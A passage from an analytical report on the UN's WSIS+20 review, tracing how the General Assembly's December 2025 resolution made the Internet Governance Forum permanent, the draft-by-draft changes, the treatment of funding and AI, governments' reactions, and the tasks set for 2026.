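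Much of the remaining material, including the Messages on closing digital divides, supporting sustainable development and governing AI with respect for human rights, largely repeats the GDC's five objectives. The Messages add more when they name a specific problem or instrument, as in the request for environmental reporting on AI and the warning about private satellite companies gaining unregulated influence over internet access in foreign countries. The call for a treaty on autonomous weapons falls outside all five objectives. So does the six-part list, which turns general support for the IGF into changes that governments and the secretariat could make.

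### The proposal to end WSIS

The Internet Governance Project, a small group based at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disagreed with the premise of the review. Eleven days before the Forum, its *Should WSIS End?* (2025) argued that WSIS had served its purpose and that the disputes that created it, mostly about ICANN, were over. In the group's view, newer disputes about data, computer chips and AI had become part of the rivalry between powerful states, which did not try to resolve them in UN processes like WSIS. The group also thought that a state-run process implied that non-governmental institutions needed governments' approval.

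The Internet Governance Project proposed separating the IGF from WSIS and reforming it, not abolishing it. The reformed IGF would have no special treatment for VIPs and no separate track for parliamentarians. The Project later wrote that many people took this as an attack on multistakeholder governance, but that it had hoped to make the IGF permanent and independent, alongside ICANN and other institutions that the internet community runs itself.

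Janis Karklins, who had chaired the preparations for the Tunis summit, replied in the comments on CircleID's *Should WSIS End?* (2025). He agreed that the issues had changed since 2005, but said the IGF was already a successful stand-alone process, citing the voluntary funding it continued to attract. He considered merging WSIS with the implementation of the GDC more realistic than ending it, because the UN had ended very few of its processes. The *Non paper on WSIS plus* (2025) also favoured keeping WSIS and adding updates from the GDC.

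Karklins's point about the UN is a good reason to expect WSIS to survive, but it does little to show that WSIS is useful. An independent forum would need another way to attract ministers and ambassadors, who come to the IGF partly because the Secretary-General convenes it. The European Union's plan to place the IGF firmly inside UN DESA, by contrast, risked making it more dependent on governments.

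The Internet Governance Project also raised the issue of self-interest, expecting resistance because many people in the field had "strong sentimental and material ties" to WSIS. The way the review gathered opinion gives this objection some support. UN DESA, the IGF secretariat's parent department, was also the review's secretariat and published the summary that reported consensus on a permanent IGF. The IGF's staff edited the Messages, which included statements about the future of their own office.

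The IGF's governing bodies also had a privileged channel to the co-facilitators, who planned an informal "sounding board" of ten people to pass on views from outside government and took volunteers only from the MAG and the Leadership Panel. Janina stressed that anyone else could still contact the co-facilitators directly. The IGF Leadership Panel and Multistakeholder Advisory Group (2025) also wrote to them to praise the "unique strength of the IGF as a platform for multistakeholder dialogue".

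These objections don't make the case for renewal wrong. People who use a forum often know best what it is worth, and governments that help to pay for it, such as Norway, also wanted it to continue. The best evidence comes from the Internet Governance Project, whose *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025) in July called the IGF the "most significant and enduring achievement" of WSIS. *IGP comment on WSIS+20*, by the group's founder, Mueller (2025), summarised its position as a permanent IGF with more independence from the UN and a larger role for national and regional forums in setting the IGF's agenda. A critic who wanted to end WSIS thus agreed with the Messages that the IGF should last. The objection about self-interest is stronger against the Messages' unsupported praise of the IGF and against the assumption that it had to remain within the UN.

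## What the General Assembly decided and what has followed

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent in resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the WSIS+20 review. The resolution also covers many of the requests in the Lillestrøm Messages on funding, regional forums and coordination within the UN, usually in general terms. Most of this was already in the first draft, which the co-facilitators published two months after the Lillestrøm meeting.

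### From the first draft to adoption

That "zero draft" appeared on 29 August, according to Afnic, the organisation that runs France's .fr domain. Paragraph 115 of ITU's *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), the copy the ITU circulated to one of its working groups, contains the decision that the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". The preamble lists the outcomes of the Norway meeting "among other inputs" on which the text builds. The permanent mandate and the reference to Norway were therefore both in the text from the start, and both are in the adopted resolution.

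The later drafts changed the terms of the mandate more than the mandate itself.

| Draft | Permanent mandate | Funding proposal | Dialogue among governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | One sentence | Secretary-General to make proposals, no deadline | None |
| 7 November | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| 3 December | Adds a UN DESA secretariat, staff and resources | Due by the end of the Assembly's 80th session, mixing core UN funds and voluntary contributions | None |
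| 11 December | Nearly unchanged | Same deadline and mix | Consider a "segment" for governments and other groups |
| 13 December | Unchanged | Same deadline, mix removed | Work on a segment for governments, open to everyone |
| 17 December, adopted | Unchanged | Unchanged | Work on a dialogue, with everyone taking part |

In edits dated 21 October, the United States reserved its position on the entire AI and internet governance sections, neither accepting nor rejecting them. Its only edit to the sentence on permanence was grammatical. The UN General Assembly draft of 7 November kept that sentence as it was.

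The final negotiations began on 9 December and nearly failed. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor and former ICANN board member, describes them in CircleID's *WSIS+20* (2025). By 11 December, most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that governments have not agreed on. The co-facilitators then circulated a new draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. A handful of governments objected to 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document.

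The draft of 13 December also met opposition. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, worked out a compromise overnight, which delegations received on the morning of 16 December as the high-level meeting began. Afnic gives much the same account. According to Kleinwächter, the United States had indicated that it might call for a vote, and a group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF. No government called for a vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted the document without one.

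Kleinwächter also writes that "nobody challenged the proposal to make the IGF permanent" in these talks. The disputes were about development finance and the role of governments, which had also divided the summit in 2005.

### Requests and results

The table compares the main institutional requests in the Messages with the resolution. The last column shows how much of each result was already in the August draft.

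| Request in the Messages | Result, with paragraph numbers | In the August draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or permanent mandate | Permanent forum with a UN DESA secretariat (99) | Yes, except the secretariat |
| More robust funding | "Appropriate staffing and resources" (99) and a funding proposal (103) | Only an open-ended request for proposals |
| Wider sharing of outcomes and coordination with other bodies | IGF to report to UN bodies, which should take its outcomes into account (100) | Yes |
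| New procedures, including for the MAG | Better working methods and a dialogue among governments (101), nothing specific on the MAG | Working methods only |
| Links with national and regional forums | Support for these forums (102, 103) | Yes |
| No overlapping UN mandates | Coherence with the GDC (106, 120) and a joint road map (122) | Yes, in stronger terms |
| A group like the WGIG for AI and data | None | No |

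Governments chose the stronger of the two options in the Messages for the IGF's mandate, which no longer has an expiry date. The Assembly will review WSIS as a whole again in 2035 and could revisit the decision.

Funding is less settled. Before the adoption, the UN Secretariat told delegates that paragraphs 99 and 103 would cost an estimated $1,429,100, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). UN DESA's estimated share was $1,266,400, which included six posts, one of them at D1, a director-level grade. That post was a concrete step towards the European Union's proposal for the IGF secretariat to have a director. But the UN Secretariat warned that it could carry out the work only if the UN had enough cash.

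The General Assembly did not settle how the IGF will be funded in the long term. In their draft of 3 December, the co-facilitators specified a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions, but in the final text the Assembly asked only for a proposal "to ensure sustainable funding". A plan that relied almost entirely on donors, as the IGF long has, could meet that description.

In paragraph 100, the Assembly responds to the request that more decision-makers hear about the IGF's work. The paragraph lists the WSIS Forum among the bodies that should take IGF outcomes into account, which also relates to the Messages' complaint that the two meetings are poorly coordinated. It does not merge the meetings or give them a joint programme, and a UN agency could comply by reading a summary of the IGF's outcomes.

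The dialogue among governments came from governments that wanted a larger role in the IGF, not from the Messages. The UN General Assembly draft of 11 December mentioned only a segment between governments and other groups. The draft of 13 December changed this to a segment for dialogue "amongst governments", open to everyone. The adopted text drops the word "segment", so the IGF could hold anything from a single session to a regular track. The Assembly also welcomed the MAG's work (paragraph 97) but did not address the Messages' concern about keeping experience within it.

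Governments left the action lines unchanged. Instead of adding one on gender, as a speaker in Lillestrøm had proposed, they called for gender equality to be "a core theme" in the work on all of them. The Messages also asked for a real role in the review for people outside government, and this request was partly met. People outside government commented on successive drafts, but according to Kleinwächter, even the informal sounding board could not send a silent observer to the final negotiations.

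The drafts moved steadily away from merging the GDC with WSIS. In the August draft, the planned road map was meant to "integrate" GDC commitments into the WSIS architecture, but in the final version it is meant to "strengthen coherence" between the two. The UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates UN agencies' work in this field, has to write the road map. Under paragraph 125, the IGF will contribute to the Assembly's 2027 review of the GDC.

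### What the resolution says about AI

Governments agreed on less about AI than the co-facilitators first proposed. In the August draft, they would "reaffirm" the GDC's approach to governing AI. From 13 December, the text used "note" instead, which in UN usage acknowledges something without endorsing it. The August draft also had a paragraph acknowledging that AI could harm jobs, the environment, human rights and reliable information. The AI section adopted in December has no such paragraph, although the digital economy section says that AI may displace some jobs.

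Most of what remains concerns training and access. Paragraph 85 encourages partnerships to give developing countries more access to open AI models, training data and computing power, and to help small firms take part. The Messages make similar points about smaller states and start-ups. Paragraph 86 calls on a working group of UN agencies to map existing training programmes and fill gaps, including through a fellowship for government officials. The August draft would have had the Secretary-General set up the fellowship and a separate research programme.

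Paragraph 87 covers the two UN bodies on AI that governments agreed to in the GDC. It notes the work to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel, which will assess evidence on AI's effects, risks and opportunities, and welcomes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups. The AI section gives the IGF no role in either body. Data governance stays with the existing UN working group. Governments thus assigned both subjects of the proposed WGIG-style group to other bodies, and recorded no discussion of the proposal.

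The clearest AI request in the Messages was for reporting on energy, emissions and water. The August draft included a similar request. Its paragraph on the energy use of digital technology, including AI, called for "global reporting standards on environmental impacts". The United States reserved its position on the whole environmental section. The corresponding paragraph in the 7 November draft still expresses concern about AI's energy demand but no longer calls for reporting standards. The drafts do not give a reason for the change.

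### Whether the Messages influenced the result

The argument that the Messages influenced the resolution rests mainly on its preamble, in which governments describe the resolution as "building on" the outcomes of the Norway meeting. The same sentence lists a 20-year review by the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (the UN body that monitors WSIS), the WSIS Forum's high-level event, UNESCO consultations, other conferences, and contributions from the agencies responsible for the action lines. It does not name the Messages, and "outcomes" could equally mean the parliamentarians' statement, the summary report or the co-facilitators' own consultation in Lillestrøm.

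The timing is compatible with influence. On 20 June, three days before the Forum, the co-facilitators had not "hint[ed] about any particular choice" on the mandate, according to *The WSIS+20 Elements Paper Has Been Released* (Rosas, 2025), which was addressed to members of the Internet Society, an international organisation that supports the open internet. Ten weeks later, the co-facilitators proposed making the mandate permanent.

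But several other groups made the same request in those ten weeks. On 25 June, two days before the secretariat published a draft of the Messages, Lokaale observed near-unanimity on the mandate. In July, the IGF Leadership Panel and Multistakeholder Advisory Group urged the co-facilitators to be "unequivocal" about a permanent mandate in the zero draft. Digital Watch also reported broad agreement on permanence and sustainable funding at an online consultation with 66 speakers. All of these were firmer than the request in the Messages.

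A better test is to trace unusual ideas. The WGIG proposal was the most distinctive institutional idea in the Messages, and it is absent from the resolution. The joint road map is in the resolution, although the Messages left it out. A Swiss official proposed one at the Lillestrøm consultation, and the co-facilitators included it in their first draft. This shows that an idea voiced in Lillestrøm could reach the text without appearing in a Message. It does not prove that the Swiss proposal was the source, because the resolution says that the road map is consistent with recommendations from the UN's Economic and Social Council.

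Several kinds of evidence could show whether the Messages influenced the General Assembly's text or merely agreed with it. The co-facilitators' working notes might link a sentence to a particular Message, or a delegation might have changed its position after June and cited the Messages as a reason. Wording found in the Messages but in no other submission would also help, and the call for environmental reporting would be a good place to start. The drafts alone are not enough because they don't explain why the text changed.

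The Lillestrøm meeting most likely helped the co-facilitators confirm that a permanent mandate had wide support, and the Messages probably added little to what they had already heard in person. The Forum would still have been useful in this way, even if the Messages did not persuade governments to renew its mandate.

### Reactions to the permanent mandate

The Internet Society was among the most enthusiastic about the decision. Two days after the adoption, Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called it "a significant victory" that would let the IGF community plan its programme and finances for the long term. The society has an interest in the result because it is, as its representative told the Assembly, a "long-standing funder" of the IGF. The argument about planning is sound, but it depends on funding. Afnic also welcomed the decision but cautioned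 that a permanent IGF still required work on methods and funding.

Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, which had wanted an independent IGF, saw a risk in the same paragraph. It argued that the Assembly had instead brought the IGF "inside the multilateral system", where governments make the decisions. In its view, the UN had absorbed the long dispute between state control and self-governance by the internet community without settling it. The group was more positive about the dialogue among governments, which it considered better than the separate, governments-only forum some developing countries had wanted, because states would have to discuss their positions with everyone else.

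The IGF was already a UN meeting with a secretariat under UN DESA, so the word "absorbed" somewhat overstates the change. The new element is the prospect of permanent posts under UN budget rules. This could protect the IGF if donors lose interest, but it could also expose the IGF to the UN's cash shortages and to governments that use budget negotiations to gain influence.

Kleinwächter gave the resolution qualified approval, calling it "a small light of hope". He described it as the lowest level at which adversaries could agree, and thought that its modest ambitions had saved the process. He cited as progress its 51 references to stakeholders and the multistakeholder approach, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda and 19 in the 2015 review. The count shows that governments now use this language more readily, but it is weak evidence of their conduct. Kleinwächter himself wrote that many of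 them support the idea only in words.

Many governments welcomed the permanent mandate at the high-level meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session*. The objections came in the formal statements around the adoption, and most concerned other parts of the text.

The United States expressed "serious reservations" about international organisations setting standards that legitimise international governance of the internet. It opposed the references to the GDC and the scientific panel on AI, and described the AI fellowship and research programme as "more bureaucracy". It also objected to the language on disinformation and hate speech as a threat to free expression. But it supported the multistakeholder model and did not specifically criticise the IGF's permanence. Argentina also distanced itself from the GDC.

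Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The group regretted that the text did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that countries share a duty but those with more resources should do more. It wanted stronger commitments on finance and complained that negotiators had weakened the language on dialogue among governments. It also criticised the lack of transparency in the final stage of the talks.

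India, a member of the group, was more favourable. It welcomed the permanent mandate and thought the AI fellowship could be a "game-changer" for developing countries. It also emphasised "the primary role of states" in global decisions and wanted the text to be clearer on this point.

Iran's objection bears most directly on the IGF. The Tunis Agenda called for "enhanced cooperation", a vague term for governments working together on an equal footing on internet policy. Iran argued that the resolution treats the IGF as a substitute for this cooperation, when it should be a complement. The Internet Governance Project fears that a permanent IGF will give governments too much influence, while Iran fears it will give them too little. Paragraph 101 is vague enough to allow either outcome, so the result depends on how the IGF organises the dialogue.

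### The deadlines for 2026 and the Nairobi meeting

The resolution left several important tasks for the following year. The table lists what was due, based on the resolution and on plans as of December 2025. It does not show whether the work was completed.

| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for sustainable IGF funding | Secretary-General, with UN DESA | By the end of the Assembly's 80th session, in September 2026 |
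| Joint WSIS–GDC road map | UN Group on the Information Society | 2026 session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development |
| Report on AI training programmes and gaps | UN agencies' working group on AI | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in July 2026 |
| Progress report on the IGF's working methods | IGF | Every year, to the same commission |

The funding proposal matters most to the IGF, but the resolution requires only a proposal, which would not by itself secure any money. Judging it requires knowing how much it assigns to the regular UN budget, whether it keeps the six posts beyond the first year, and whether the Assembly approved it.

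The road map should be judged by whether it assigns each GDC commitment to a named body. The UN Group on the Information Society had already matched those commitments to existing WSIS structures in a matrix. A road map that only repeated the matrix would do little to reduce the overlap that the Messages warned about.

The organisers planned to hold the first Global Dialogue alongside the 2026 WSIS Forum, which would put AI governance next to the older WSIS process but not inside the IGF. On 14 July 2026, under the headline "The Need to Reimagine the WSIS Forum", the Internet Society wrote that the Forum had shown the strength of a committed community but had also "exposed clear challenges".

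The next IGF, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, will be the first annual meeting since the Assembly made the Forum permanent, and so the first at which governments could hold the new dialogue. The resolution requires only that the IGF work on establishing the dialogue and that all stakeholders take part. It leaves open whether other groups may speak as freely as governments and whether the dialogue should produce a text. According to Kleinwächter, some governments had sought a track that could negotiate recommendations during the talks on the resolution, but supporters of the IGF refused.

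Paragraph 102 encourages governments and others from developing countries to discuss "emerging technologies" at the IGF, so the Nairobi meeting can address AI without a new mandate. The IGF has a narrower formal route into UN decisions, which is to contribute to the 2027 review of the GDC, including its objective on AI. The Nairobi meeting is well timed for that.
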